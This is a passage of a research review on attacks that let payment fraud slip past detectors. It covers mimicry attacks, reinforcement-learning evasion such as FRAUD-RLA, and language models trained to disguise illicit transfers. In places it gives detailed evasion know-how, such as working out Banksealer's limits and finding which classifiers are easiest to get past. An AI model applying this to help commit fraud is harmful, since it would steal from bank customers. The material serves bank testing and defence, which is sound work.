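The spending plans are hard to believe. In Biarese's version of the newer dataset, the median genuine transfer was €589, so a payment of €15,000 is about 25 times the median. The plans take between €50,000 and €100,000 from each victim. The datasets don't record balances, so the researchers couldn't check whether a randomly chosen customer had that much to steal. The simulation also has no transfer limits or blocking rules. The totals in millions of euros are therefore useful for comparing detectors, but they are poor estimates of what a real attack would cost a bank.

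## Can fraud pass by imitating genuine customers?

A mimicry attack needs only genuine payments to copy, with no surrogate or examples of fraud. A criminal can imitate one particular victim, which takes that person's payment history, or customers in general, which takes only a sample of payments. Imitating customers in general is much easier, but it does little for a card thief who can't get the card's history.

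### From system calls to payments

The idea comes from research on computer break-ins. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied detectors that watch a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system for actions such as opening a file. The detector they attacked, pH, records every run of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use and treats any other run of six as a sign of attack.

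Suppose an attacker has taken over the program and wants it to do harm. A mimicry attack exists if some sequence of calls achieves the attacker's goal and the detector accepts it. To get more sequences that achieve the goal, Wagner and Soto padded the harmful calls with others that do nothing, such as opening a file that doesn't exist. They then searched automatically for a padded version that the detector would accept.

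They started from an existing attack on a file server. No padded version of it worked, because normal use never led to three of its calls. They dropped those calls, settled for adding a hidden administrator account, and found a sequence of 135 calls, eight of them harmful, that raised no alarm. They checked the sequence against the detector's records but didn't build a working attack from it.

In a payment system, *A* and *M* always overlap, because a thief who buys something for 30 euros does the same thing as a customer who buys it. The thief cares about how much money they can steal within the overlap.

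Padding also works differently with payments, because each extra payment costs money and raises the card's count and total, while a system call that does nothing is free. Padding may still be worthwhile for a criminal who controls an account for months. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who describe the payment company Ant International's fraud model *TRIDENT-Seq*, list the slow build-up of routine activity among the patterns that take several payments to recognise.

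The largest difference is what the attacker can learn about normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto assumed that attackers know the detector's algorithm and can guess most of its record of normal behaviour, because the same software behaves similarly on different machines. Bank customers differ far more than copies of a program do, so a criminal has to obtain the victim's history or imitate an average customer.

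### Imitating one victim

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, adapted the attack to bank transfers. Their target was Banksealer, the profiling system that the same group attacked again in its 2020 surrogate experiment. As in that experiment, the attacker can read the victim's past transfers and make new ones, here through malware. The attacker also knows Banksealer's algorithm, so this isn't strictly a black-box attack. The attacker can therefore calculate an approximate score directly, without training a surrogate.

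Banksealer keeps a local profile of each customer, which records how often each kind of amount, time, recipient and connection occurs in the customer's past transfers. When a new transfer arrives, it looks up the frequency *f* of each value, scaled so that the customer's most common value has *f* = 1, and computes

risk = amount × [*w*₁ log(1/*f*₁) + *w*₂ log(1/*f*₂) + …]

where the weights *w* add up to 1. A temporal profile sets limits on the customer's total amount, number of transfers per day and number per month. Each limit is the customer's average plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure usually varies.

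The attacker can choose only the amount and time of each transfer. The attack picks the set of transfers that moves the most money while keeping

- the risk of every transfer below a chosen target;
- the total amount below the customer's limit;
- the number of transfers per day below its limit;
- the number of transfers per month below its limit.

Ordinary optimisation software can solve this problem.

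Suppose 80% of a customer's transfers are for less than 100 euros and 20% are for 100 to 500 euros, and that 60% are made in the morning and 30% in the afternoon. The table leaves out the recipient and the connection, which the attacker can't choose, and gives the amount and the time equal weight.

| Transfer | *f* for amount | *f* for time | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| €90 in the morning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
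| €400 in the morning | 0.25 | 1 | 277 |
| €400 in the afternoon | 0.25 | 0.5 | 416 |

With a risk target of 300, the attacker could send 400 euros in the morning but not in the afternoon. The limit on the monthly total may still rule out the morning transfer. If the customer's transfers average 800 euros a month with a standard deviation of 200, the limit is 1,000 euros. A customer who spends the usual amount leaves the attacker about 200 euros, which is too little for the transfer. Customers with irregular spending are worth more to this attacker because a larger standard deviation raises the limit.

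### How much Banksealer caught

Carminati and colleagues used 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers of a large Italian bank. They built the profiles from the first seven months of data and tested on the eighth, with the frauds added. The attacker aimed to keep each fraud's risk at or below either the median or the 75th percentile of the ranking. The researchers submitted either all of the roughly 10,000 frauds the attack generated or only 1% of them. They put the bank's review capacity at 1% to 5% of transactions.

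The table shows the share of frauds caught when the attacker submitted about 100 of them. The ranges cover both risk targets. Thinly profiled customers have made few transfers, so Banksealer has to use the profiles of similar customers.

| Transfers reviewed | Well-profiled customers only | With thinly profiled customers |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 1% | 19–20% | 5–8% |
| Riskiest 5% | 100% | 30–43% |
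| Riskiest 11% | – | 100% |

The disguise helped. Among well-profiled customers, Banksealer caught 70% of undisguised frauds sent from a domestic address to a domestic account, when analysts reviewed only as many transfers as there were frauds. In the mimicry test, reviewing 1% of transfers, or about six per fraud, still caught only a fifth of the frauds. Much of the difference probably comes from the amounts, because Banksealer multiplies its score by the amount and the undisguised frauds were for 10,000 to 50,000 euros each.

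The attacker tried to hide the frauds among ordinary transfers, at or below the median or upper quartile of the risk ranking, but every fraud against a well-profiled customer ended up in the riskiest 5%. One likely reason is that the attacker predicts each month's scores from the month before, and customers' habits change. The attack also maximises the money moved, which pushes transfers as close to the limits as possible and leaves no room for prediction errors.

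The outcome therefore depends mostly on how many transfers the bank can review. A bank that reviews 1% misses four-fifths of these frauds, even among its best-profiled customers. To catch them all, analysts would have to check about 3,000 transfers for every 100 frauds, or about 8,000 if thinly profiled customers are included.

When the attacker submitted all 10,000 frauds, reviewing the riskiest 1% of transfers caught only 3% to 4% of them. That was close to the maximum possible, because 82% to 90% of the reviewed transfers to or from well-profiled customers were frauds. Reviewing as many transfers as there were frauds caught 85% to 88%, or 70% to 77% with thinly profiled customers included. Carminati and colleagues rely partly on these higher figures when they conclude that Banksealer mitigates the attack. But 10,000 transfers is more than a tenth of the month's traffic, and the bank's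 analysts can check at most half that share.

The temporal profile did worst, because three of the attack's four constraints keep it under that profile's limits. It had done well against a cruder imitation, in which the fraudster makes one small or medium transfer a day for a month during working hours. With domestic recipients and well-profiled customers, the local profile caught 35% to 41% of those frauds, and the temporal profile raised this to between 68% and 74%. An attacker making small, regular transfers still needed to know the temporal profile's limits to evade it.

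The bank had no known frauds, so the researchers had to invent all of them, and the results are sensitive to what they invented. Banksealer did far worse on the ordinary frauds invented for the 2020 experiment. Carminati and colleagues say the attack requires the victim's whole history and a good estimate of the bank's settings for Banksealer's parameters, which is much harder to get. In 2018 they knew of no banking malware that did anything like this.

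Profiling each customer separately makes the attack more work. If a bank used one profile for everyone, an attacker could work out the limits once and reuse them on every account, whereas with separate profiles the attacker has to watch each new victim and calculate the limits again.

### Imitating customers in general

A thief with only a stolen card number can't do any of this, because the card's history is out of sight. Lunghi and colleagues tested a version of mimicry for this thief in *FRAUD-RLA*, as a baseline for their own reinforcement learning attack. They ran both attacks on the same test bed, which uses three sources of data:

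- **Simulated card payments.** A generator from the Fraud Detection Handbook has invented customers make payments at invented terminals and adds frauds that follow set patterns. The features keep their meaning, so the researchers could separate raw features from card and terminal aggregates.
- **Real card payments.** These are the public European payments from 2013, with 30 features each. Most of the features are principal components, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control.
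- **Artificial classification problems.** These consist of clusters of points that have nothing to do with payments. One has 16 features and well-separated classes, another has 64 features and well-separated classes, and the hardest has 64 features and classes that overlap.

All the data contain equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine records. The targets are a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejects any payment with an extreme value in any feature. The paper defines extreme as "the 10% most extreme values in the training set", which probably means the outer tenth of each feature's range. If the rule instead rejected a tenth of payments on each of 30 independent features, only about 4% of genuine payments would pass (0.9³⁰), yet mimicry got 99% of its payments through on the real card data.

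In each round, the test bed supplies the known and unknown features and the attacker fills in the controllable ones. The payment passes if both the rule and the model accept it. The features outside the attacker's control seem to come from existing frauds, since the attack algorithm takes a set of frauds as input. They stay fixed whatever the attacker chooses. If the attacker raises the amount from 40 to 120 euros, the card's 24-hour total doesn't change in the test, so some of the tested payments couldn't happen in practice.

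The mimicry attack itself is very simple. The attacker fits a statistical distribution to 1,000 genuine payments and draws the controllable features from it at random. An unlabelled sample would do, since at a fraud rate of 0.2% it would contain only about two frauds. Lunghi and colleagues tried four distributions:

- a uniform distribution, which is the random sampling described earlier;
- separate normal distributions (bell curves), one for each feature;
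- a joint normal distribution, which also copies the correlations between features, such as larger amounts at certain times of day;
- a mixture of ten joint normal distributions, which can represent several types of customer.

The table shows how often the resulting payments passed the random forest on the simulated card data.

| Features out of the attacker's reach | Uniform | Separate normals | Joint normal | Mixture of ten |
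|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 67% | 84% | 85% |
| Terminal aggregates | 39% | 40% | 52% | 57% |
| Card aggregates | 66% | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| Card and terminal aggregates | 26% | 23% | 23% | 23% |

Copying the correlations added about 17 points when the attacker controlled every feature. It added nothing when the attacker controlled neither set of aggregates, because little correlation was left to copy. Fitting the distributions to the whole training set instead of 1,000 payments changed no figure in the table by more than one point.

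The top row is for an attacker who can write to the card's and the terminal's history, which no card thief can do. In the realistic bottom row, mimicry got 23% to 26% of payments through, but the random forest already missed about 18% of ordinary frauds. Choosing the raw features to look genuine therefore gained the thief only five to eight percentage points. The true gain may be slightly larger, because the 18% is for the random forest alone and the rule would have stopped some of those frauds.

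The next table repeats this comparison for all the data and both classifiers, using whichever distribution did best. In the last column, the attacker can't control the card and terminal aggregates in the simulated data, or three-quarters of the features in the other data.

| Data | Classifier | Ordinary frauds missed | Mimicry, every feature controllable | Mimicry, most features out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
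| Simulated cards | Random forest | 18% | 86% | 26% |
| Simulated cards | Neural network | 19% | 90% | 33% |
| Real cards | Random forest | 9% | 99% | 34–35% |
| Real cards | Neural network | 10% | 94% | 26–28% |
| 16 features, separated | Random forest | 0% | 100% | 1–3% |
| 16 features, separated | Neural network | 0% | 100% | 2–4% |
| 64 features, separated | Random forest | 1% | 100% | 4% |
| 64 features, separated | Neural network | 1% | 100% | 8–9% |
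| 64 features, overlapping | Random forest | 26% | 72% | 37–38% |
| 64 features, overlapping | Neural network | 17% | 80% | 33% |

Mimicry always loses most of its effect when the attacker controls few features. It helps most on the real card payments, where it gets about a quarter more frauds past the random forest than would have passed anyway. The researchers randomly chose which features the attacker controlled, so this result doesn't describe any particular thief. The artificial problems show that imitation achieves almost nothing when the features the attacker can't change already separate fraud from genuine payments.

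On the real payments, mimicry succeeded more often against the random forest than against the neural network in every setting. With a quarter of the features unknown, it succeeded 91% of the time against the random forest and 58% against the neural network. On the simulated payments, the random forest was more robust to mimicry. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that random forests are more robust than neural networks, but these mixed results make the choice between the two less clear for this attack.

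The classifiers in the test bed were also stricter than a bank's could be. On the simulated data, the random forest flagged about 4% of genuine payments, judging by its reported precision and recall. A bank that can review only 1% of payments would have to raise its threshold, which would let through more mimicry and more ordinary fraud. A test of a live system should measure the share of each that gets through at the bank's own threshold, because the difference between the two shares is the effect of mimicry.

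This attack appeals to thieves mainly because it works equally well from the first card, whereas a learning attacker has to lose cards before improving.

### Would a better generator help?

A bell curve is a crude model of how people spend. Since 2025, researchers have built much more elaborate generators, which learn from real payments and produce new ones, but these probably wouldn't help a card thief much. All four distributions did about equally badly when the thief could set only the raw features, which suggests that the thief was limited by a lack of control rather than by the quality of the imitation.

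Mimicry attacks could matter more when a criminal opens an account under an invented identity and uses it normally for months before stealing. The criminal creates the account's history, so the card aggregates are no longer hidden. The closest setting in the test bed is the one where only the terminal aggregates were out of reach, and mimicry there succeeded up to 57% of the time against the random forest. That figure is probably too high for a real account, because the criminal still can't set the aggregates freely and has to pay for every purchase in the history.

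The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* says that fraudsters program AI tools to imitate normal spending by choosing suitable times, merchants and amounts. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* also warns that advanced schemes can simulate normal transactions to get past risk scoring. Neither gives any measurements, so they are evidence of the US central bank's concern but not of how often the method works.

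To imitate an account over several months, a generator has to produce a believable sequence of payments, and common generators are bad at this. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) tests four of them on a public set of online purchases. The benchmark measures how far generated data differ from real data in payment timing, bursts of activity and how often cards break rules such as "no more than three payments an hour". It then divides the result by the difference between two random halves of the real data. A perfect generator would score about 1, and these four scored from 24 to 39.

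Part of the cause is that some generators produce each payment independently of the others on the same card. Sajja proves that such generators can't reproduce the runs of short gaps between payments that are typical of fraud, however much data they learn from. The benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about mimicry, though, because they measure how well generators copy fraudsters. A fraudster trying to pass as genuine would copy honest customers, who rarely pay in bursts.

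Newer generators model whole sequences of transactions. *PersonaLedger* (2026) has language models write the transactions of invented people and checks the results against rules. *TransactionGPT* (2025) learns from billions of real transactions, which a criminal is very unlikely to have. Both projects are defensive, with uses such as detecting identity theft or anomalies.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) is the closest work on attacks, though it isn't specific to payments. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short code and rebuilds the record from it. The attack changes the code instead of the record, so the rebuilt record tends to resemble real data. The paper scales the attack's success rate by the share of altered records that still look typical. Attacks that changed the records directly, with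 the same limit on the size of the change, produced from 0% to 100% outliers depending on the dataset. An attacker who edits features directly therefore can't rely on the result looking normal, but the autoencoder attack still assumes that the attacker can set the features.

A convincing imitation may need more than plausible amounts and times. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He, Han and colleagues at Ant International argue that generators must also capture how people react to events, such as whether they switch cards after a decline. Their generator learns this from real fraudsters' payments and a simulation of the company's own responses, neither of which an outsider would have. They use its output to train detectors.

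Detectors can learn to rely less on the features that are easiest to copy. Han and colleagues trained their model to pick, from several candidates, the payments that followed the earlier part of a payment history. When they chose the candidates at random, the model could succeed by comparing the number, size and timing of payments, which a simple mimic copies. When they chose candidates similar in those respects, the model had to learn subtler habits, such as how often a customer changes card or device. On data from a digital wallet, this raised the share of fraud caught from 5.6% to 24.6%, with the company intervening in 0.5% of payments in both cases. The gain was on ordinary fraud, and a mimicry attack on the finished model would show how much of it holds against criminals who try to look normal.

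## Can a fraudster learn what passes by trial and error?

Unlike mimicry, a reinforcement learning attack uses the bank's responses. A program called an agent earns a reward for each payment that passes and shifts towards the kinds of payment that pass. It needs no data to start with, but it loses cards while it learns. In the main published test, on simulated card data, the agent got nearly all of its payments past a neural network even when it had no access to the card's or the terminal's history. Under the same conditions, it did barely better than mimicry against a random forest, though it did well against random forests in several other settings.

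### Learning to get malware past a detector

Security researchers first used these attacks on malware detectors. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to alter malicious Windows programs until a detector stopped flagging them. The detector was a gradient-boosted model that caught about 90% of malicious files and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless ones. The agent could make up to ten changes to a file, such as compressing it or renaming one of its sections. After each change, the detector classified the file, and the agent received a reward of 10 if the result was "harmless" and 0 otherwise.

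The researchers trained four agents on different collections of malware and allowed each 50,000 changes. Each agent found between 619 and 2,444 altered files that evaded the detector, at best one for every 20 changes. On 200 new files from each collection, the agents succeeded 10% to 24% of the time. Random changes succeeded 9% to 23% of the time, and the gap was never more than three percentage points, too small to mean much with 200 files. The researchers ran ten of the altered files, and two no longer worked properly.

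Later attacks evaded detection far more often. *MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that one or two changes to a file were usually enough and that their order rarely mattered. It therefore treated each change, together with any content it added to the file, as a separate option with an unknown success rate, and searched for the options that worked best. It evaded two machine-learning detectors 74% to 97% of the time and commercial antivirus products 32% to 48% of the time. *MERLIN* (2022) reports a 70% evasion rate against a well-known commercial product.

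These methods don't carry over directly to payments, for two reasons. The malware agent starts from a file that already does what the attacker wants, and if the detector flags it, the agent can edit it again. A thief whose card the bank has blocked can't adjust the payment and resubmit it. Malware successes are also reusable, and Song and colleagues even saved the content that had worked in one file to use in others. Twenty attempts per success is acceptable for a file that works everywhere, but a thief with the same success rate would lose 19 cards for each payment that went through.

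### The life of one stolen card

In 2018, researchers at the University of Virginia applied reinforcement learning to card fraud. Mead, Lewris and colleagues, in *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, modelled the life of a stolen card as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next situation depends only on the current one and on the choice made. The situation is the number of small and large payments made so far. At each step the thief chooses between them:

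- a small payment earns $5 if it passes;
- a large payment earns $50 if it passes;
- a declined payment earns nothing and ends the card's life;
- the card itself costs $50, and the bank always declines a sixth payment.

A thief can make at most $200 from a card, by getting five large payments through. Five small payments bring in only $25, half the price of the card, so small payments are useful only if they help later large ones pass.

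The agent learns by averaging. For each situation and choice, it records how much the card went on to earn, and updates the average *Q* after each new result *G*:

*Q* ← *Q* + (*G* − *Q*)/*N*

where *N* is the number of results so far. If three cards open with a large payment and end up earning $50, −$50 and $150, the average goes from 50 to 0 and back to 50. The agent then prefers whichever choice has the higher average. There are only 15 situations in which the choice matters, and so only 30 averages to learn, which is why 200 cards were enough to find the best strategy.

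The researchers then changed the classifier's threshold at regular intervals while the agent was learning. With a fixed threshold, the agent found the best strategy fairly quickly and kept to it. It captured less of the available money when the threshold changed every 64 cards, and less still when it changed every 32 or every 16. Changing the threshold more often than every 16 cards made little further difference.

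This thief has a very easy problem. The classifier is a logistic regression with three inputs, all of which the thief knows: the number of small payments, the number of large ones, and the size of the new one. With a fixed threshold, the same choice always gets the same result. The classifier is also weak, with an AUC of 0.64 (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1). The experiment is good evidence that a changing classifier slows down even a well-informed learner, but the figure of 16 cards probably depends on the thief having only 30 numbers to learn.

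### How FRAUD-RLA works

The attack in *FRAUD-RLA* has many more features to deal with, most of them possibly hidden, but it ignores the order of payments. Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as

*x* = ⟨*x*_c, *x*_k, *x*_u⟩

for its controllable, known and unknown features. In each round on the test bed, the agent sees only the known features and chooses values for the controllable ones. It receives a reward of 1 if both the rule and the model accept the transaction, and 0 otherwise.

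The next round brings a new transaction with different known and unknown features. This is called a one-step partially observable Markov decision process. It is partially observable because the agent never sees *x*_u, and it has one step because each payment is a separate problem. Unlike the Virginia agent, this agent therefore can't learn to make a small payment first so that a larger one looks more normal.

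The agent draws each payment at random from a bell curve over all the controllable features. A small neural network, the actor, takes the known features and outputs the curve's centre and its covariance, which describes how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. With *C* controllable features, the network outputs *C* + *C*² numbers, which is 6 for an amount and an hour and 930 for all 30 features of the real card data.

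In most work of this kind, the agent learns only the centre of its curve, and the researchers set the spread by hand. Lunghi and colleagues made the agent learn the covariance as well, because features of real payments are related and their attacker has no data showing how. Suppose a bank accepts large payments by day and only small ones late at night. An agent that varied the amount and the hour separately would keep proposing large payments at midnight. An agent that learns the covariance can generally propose smaller payments at later hours.

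The width of the curve also controls the balance between exploration and exploitation. With a wide curve, the fraudster tries many kinds of payment and loses many cards, while with a narrow one the fraudster repeats what has already worked. The score includes every payment from the first onwards, so it reflects the losses from exploring.

The learning method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the agent's behaviour in small steps. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward, which here is the chance that a payment will pass. The difference between the actual reward and the prediction is the advantage, *A*. If the critic predicts 0.3, an accepted payment has an advantage of 0.7 and a declined one has −0.3. Training makes payments with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximising

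min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · *A*)

ρ is the new probability of proposing that payment divided by the old one, and clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a typical value, doubling the probability of an accepted payment scores no better than raising it by 20%. A few payments accepted by luck therefore can't shift the agent's choices far in the wrong direction.

The method depends on some payments passing early on. If the bank declines everything, the critic learns to predict 0, every advantage becomes 0, and the agent gets no information about which payments to try next.

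### FRAUD-RLA against mimicry

Lunghi and colleagues compared the agent with their best mimicry attack on the same test bed, against the same random forest and neural network. The next table shows the share of payments that passed on the simulated card data. The figures for FRAUD-RLA are running averages, so they include its early failures.

| Features out of the attacker's reach | Classifier | First 300 | First 1,000 | All 4,000 | Best mimicry |
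|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| None | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Terminal aggregates | Random forest | 12% | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Terminal aggregates | Neural network | 64% | 85% | 91% | 60% |
| Card aggregates | Random forest | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Card aggregates | Neural network | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| Card and terminal aggregates | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
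| Card and terminal aggregates | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The last two rows are closest to ordinary card theft. Both classifiers catch about the same share of ordinary frauds, yet the agent got 97% of its payments past the neural network and only 28% past the random forest.

In those two rows the agent seems to have had no known features to use, so it drew its payments from the same bell curve whatever the card. The 97% therefore suggests that one kind of payment gets past this neural network almost regardless of the card's and the terminal's history. Finding such a payment is much more useful to a thief than the boundary searches described earlier, which have to start again with each card. The agent found no such weakness in the random forest within 4,000 payments.

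One possible explanation is how the models combine features. A neural network adds up weighted features, so an attacker who pushes the raw features far enough in the right direction may be able to outweigh a suspicious history. In a random forest, many trees may flag the suspicious history whatever the amount. Lunghi and colleagues did not test this explanation. A bank can check its own model by changing only the raw features of known frauds and counting how many then pass.

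The agent did better on the real card payments from 2013, including against the random forest. When the attacker controlled about a quarter of the features, 64% to 69% of the agent's payments passed the random forest, compared with 34% to 35% for mimicry, and 96% passed the neural network, compared with 26% to 28% for mimicry. The researchers chose those features at random, so the results show that the agent can exploit a limited share of the inputs, but not that a thief could control those particular ones.

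Mimicry usually did better than the agent when the attacker controlled most of the features. Across all the data and both classifiers, it did better in 21 of the 82 comparisons after 4,000 payments, 14 against random forests and 7 against neural networks, and two were ties. Its largest lead was on the artificial problem with 64 features and well-separated classes. With every feature controllable, all of the mimicry payments passed the random forest, but only 53% of the agent's did. Mimicry starts among genuine payments, whereas the agent has to find them in a 64-dimensional space with almost no early rewards to guide it.

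Which attack does better also depends on the number of payments. Against the random forest on simulated cards, mimicry was ahead in all nine settings after 1,000 payments, but the agent was ahead in six of the nine after 4,000. The nine count separately the settings in which the attacker can see some aggregates but not change them. Against the neural network, the agent was already ahead in eight of nine settings after 300 payments.

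### What the learning costs

If the bank blocks a card at its first failed payment, the success rates can be converted into the number of failed payments, which is also the number of cards lost. The table is based on the assumptions that mimicry fails at a constant rate and that "history hidden" means the fraudster can't access either set of aggregates.

| Classifier and setting | Attack | Failures in first 300 | Failures in first 1,000 | Failures in 4,000 | Successes per failure |
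|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, every feature controllable | FRAUD-RLA | 255 | 630 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| | Mimicry | 42 | 140 | 560 | 6.1 |
| Random forest, history hidden | FRAUD-RLA | 228 | 750 | 2,880 | 0.39 |
| | Mimicry | 222 | 740 | 2,960 | 0.35 |
| Neural network, history hidden | FRAUD-RLA | 60 | 70 | 120 | 32 |
| | Mimicry | 201 | 670 | 2,680 | 0.49 |

In the first setting the agent lost 440 more cards than mimicry. The agent did learn, and about 88% of its last 3,000 payments passed, compared with 86% for mimicry. But at a gain of about 1.7 successful payments per hundred, it would need about 26,000 more payments to make up its early losses. This estimate is very rough, because the published rates are rounded and the agent may still have been improving, but a thief with a few hundred cards would clearly do better with mimicry.

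When the history is hidden, the agent gets 80 more of 4,000 payments past the random forest than mimicry does. At the $50 per card that Mead and colleagues assumed, each successful payment would have to bring in about $129 to cover the cards lost, compared with $142 for mimicry. Against the neural network, the agent would need only about $1.55 per successful payment.

The size of the weakness explains much of this difference. By a statistical rule of thumb, telling two success rates apart takes about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ² attempts at each, where *p* is the average of the two rates and δ is the gap between them. A thief would need about 3,500 attempts at each to tell a kind of payment that passes 29% of the time from one that passes 26% of the time, but nine at each would be enough to tell 97% from 33%. Trial and error can therefore find a large weakness in a few attempts, but finding a small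 one uses up more cards than the advantage is worth.

### Is it the most effective attack?

Lunghi and colleagues call FRAUD-RLA "the most effective attack against credit card fraud detection systems", but they compared it only with simple forms of mimicry. Their experiments therefore don't show that it is more effective than attacks such as the account takeovers that Carminati and colleagues studied, where the criminal can read the victim's history and train a surrogate model.

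The agent also earns the same reward of 1 whether the payment that passes is for 10 euros or 120. Suppose the smaller payment passes 97% of the time, the larger passes 60% of the time, and a lost card costs 50 euros. A thief would expect to make about 8 euros from each attempt at the smaller payment and 52 euros from each attempt at the larger one, but the agent would learn to make the smaller one. The published results count payments rather than euros, so some of the 97% may come from payments that few thieves would bother with. Mimicry draws its amounts from genuine payments, which makes its results easier to interpret.

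*ProFraudGuard* (Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, trained a language model to write fraudulent business registrations that a detector would score as safe. The reward included a penalty for imitating known legitimate registrations, because otherwise the model could earn it by writing harmless ones. A test on payments needs a similar safeguard, and the obvious one is to tie the reward to the amount stolen.

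Four other conditions of the test matter:

- **Balanced data.** Lunghi and colleagues argue that the balance of frauds and genuine payments doesn't directly affect their agent, which uses no training data. It does affect the classifier, though. A real bank's higher threshold would probably help the agent as well as mimicry, and the gap between them could go either way.
- **A classifier that never changes.** A gang making 100 payments a day would need 40 days for 4,000, and a bank that updates its model daily would replace it about 40 times. Some banks and shops adapt in other ways too. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that combines several risk scores and adapts as fraudsters change their behaviour. Against the neural network, however, the agent needed only about 300 payments to reach 80%, or three days at the same pace.
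- **Immediate feedback.** If the classifier scores payments only after the bank has authorised them, as in the system described earlier, the agent would see an approval every time and learn of an alert only when the card stopped working.
- **No price for a blocked card.** A failure earns 0, the same as not paying at all.

Leaving out the price of a lost card doesn't change which payment is best for the agent when all payments have the same value. If every payment is worth 1 and a lost card costs *c*, a payment that passes with probability *p* earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, or (1 + *c*)*p* − *c*. This rises with *p* whatever the value of *c*, so the best payment is always the one most likely to pass. The price still determines whether the attack makes money and how much the early failures cost. When payments differ in value, as in the example of 10 and 120 euros, it also affects which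 payment is best.

Some conditions worked against the agent. The researchers used the same PPO settings for every dataset and classifier, and call the results a lower bound on the attack's effectiveness. The agent also started with no data, while mimicry had at least 1,000 genuine payments. An attacker with such a sample could start with mimicry and then learn by trial and error, avoiding many of the early losses in the table. The experiments compare the two attacks as alternatives, so they provide little evidence about a combination. A bank that wants a strong test should include one.

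Lunghi and colleagues list obstacles to using FRAUD-RLA against a real bank, including limits on how often a card can be used and categorical features, such as the type of merchant, which a bell curve can't handle directly. Lunghi's doctoral thesis (2025) describes the attack as one example of a family that banks should be aware of and as a tool for assessing their systems, which is better supported than calling it "most effective".

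### Follow-ups since 2025

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison with mimicry. Later researchers have used similar methods mainly to produce training data for detectors, and some have included the sequence of payments that FRAUD-RLA leaves out.

The generator that He and colleagues built at Ant International is the closest to a multi-step version for payments. It chooses each payment's card, device, amount, waiting time and details such as the country, based on all earlier payments and their outcomes. At each step it draws up 64 candidate payments, 48 based on how real fraudsters moved from one payment to the next and 16 that recombine the parts of a payment more freely. It picks one, and the simulated risk system returns an outcome.

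The reward also differs. He and colleagues argue that a reward set in advance may not match what fraudsters want, so they infer it from real fraud using inverse reinforcement learning. The reward is a weighted sum of features of behaviour. One feature equals 1 when, after a risk rejection, the fraudster switches cards but keeps the same device. If a feature is more common in real fraud than in the generator's behaviour, training raises its weight, and the generator then behaves that way more often.

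The generated sequences made useful training data. In a 30-day test on live traffic, the share of all fraud that fell within the riskiest 2% of payments rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. However, the generator is rewarded for imitating known fraudsters, not for getting payments through, so the experiment doesn't show how well a multi-step learner could evade a detector.

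Research on money laundering offers a more direct test of evasion. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to disguise groups of illicit transfers by adding intermediary accounts, merging or splitting accounts, and adjusting amounts and times. The model's reward was based on a detector's scores for the transfers before and after each edit. The paper tested the method on AMLworld, an existing set of simulated transactions, and measured average precision, which is 1 when a detector ranks every illicit transfer above every legitimate one.

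| Version of the data | Graph neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Edited by the language model without training | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Edited after reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Without feedback from a detector, the edits made the illicit transfers slightly easier for XGBoost to find. With feedback, they made the transfers harder for both models to find. When a tree-based detector provided the feedback, the graph network's average precision fell further, to 0.43, so what the agent had learned carried over to a different type of model. This setting suits the attacker much better than card theft because the agent starts from existing transfers, as in the malware work, sees scores instead of approvals, and can add accounts at no cost.

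Simpler learning algorithms could be a more practical threat than those built for multi-step problems. Each round of FRAUD-RLA is one choice followed by one reward, which makes it a contextual bandit problem. Lunghi and colleagues suggest trying algorithms designed for such problems, but no results on payments seem to have appeared yet.

The malware attack of Song and colleagues uses Thompson sampling, a bandit method that keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option. An option with three successes and one failure has an average estimate of 0.67, while an untried one has an average of 0.5 and a much wider range. The program draws a random number from each range and picks the option with the highest, so it mostly repeats what works but sometimes tries the others.

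A bandit choosing among a few dozen types of payment would have far less to learn than a network that produces up to 930 numbers. If the neural network's weakness is as large as the 97% suggests, a bandit might find it with even fewer cards than FRAUD-RLA used. It would probably do no better than FRAUD-RLA against the random forest on simulated cards with the history hidden, where there was little weakness to find. A bank can test this on a copy of its own classifier for almost nothing, since failed attempts don't use up any cards.

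## How much do the results depend on the way the test is run?

The success rates in the earlier sections come from tests that differ in their data, classifiers and what they allow the attacker to do. Zeng and colleagues built *FraudBench* to find out how much the rules of a test alone affect the results. They ran the same attack on the same neural network under different rules, and on one dataset the number of usable successes ranged from roughly 4 to 2,800.

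### One attack under different rules

FraudBench covers four public datasets:

- the European card payments from 2013, with 0.17% fraud;
- IEEE-CIS, a set of 590,540 online purchases, with 3.5% fraud;
- Lending Club, a set of 1.34 million loans, of which 20% ended in default;
- Sparkov, a set of 1.3 million simulated card payments, with 0.6% fraud.

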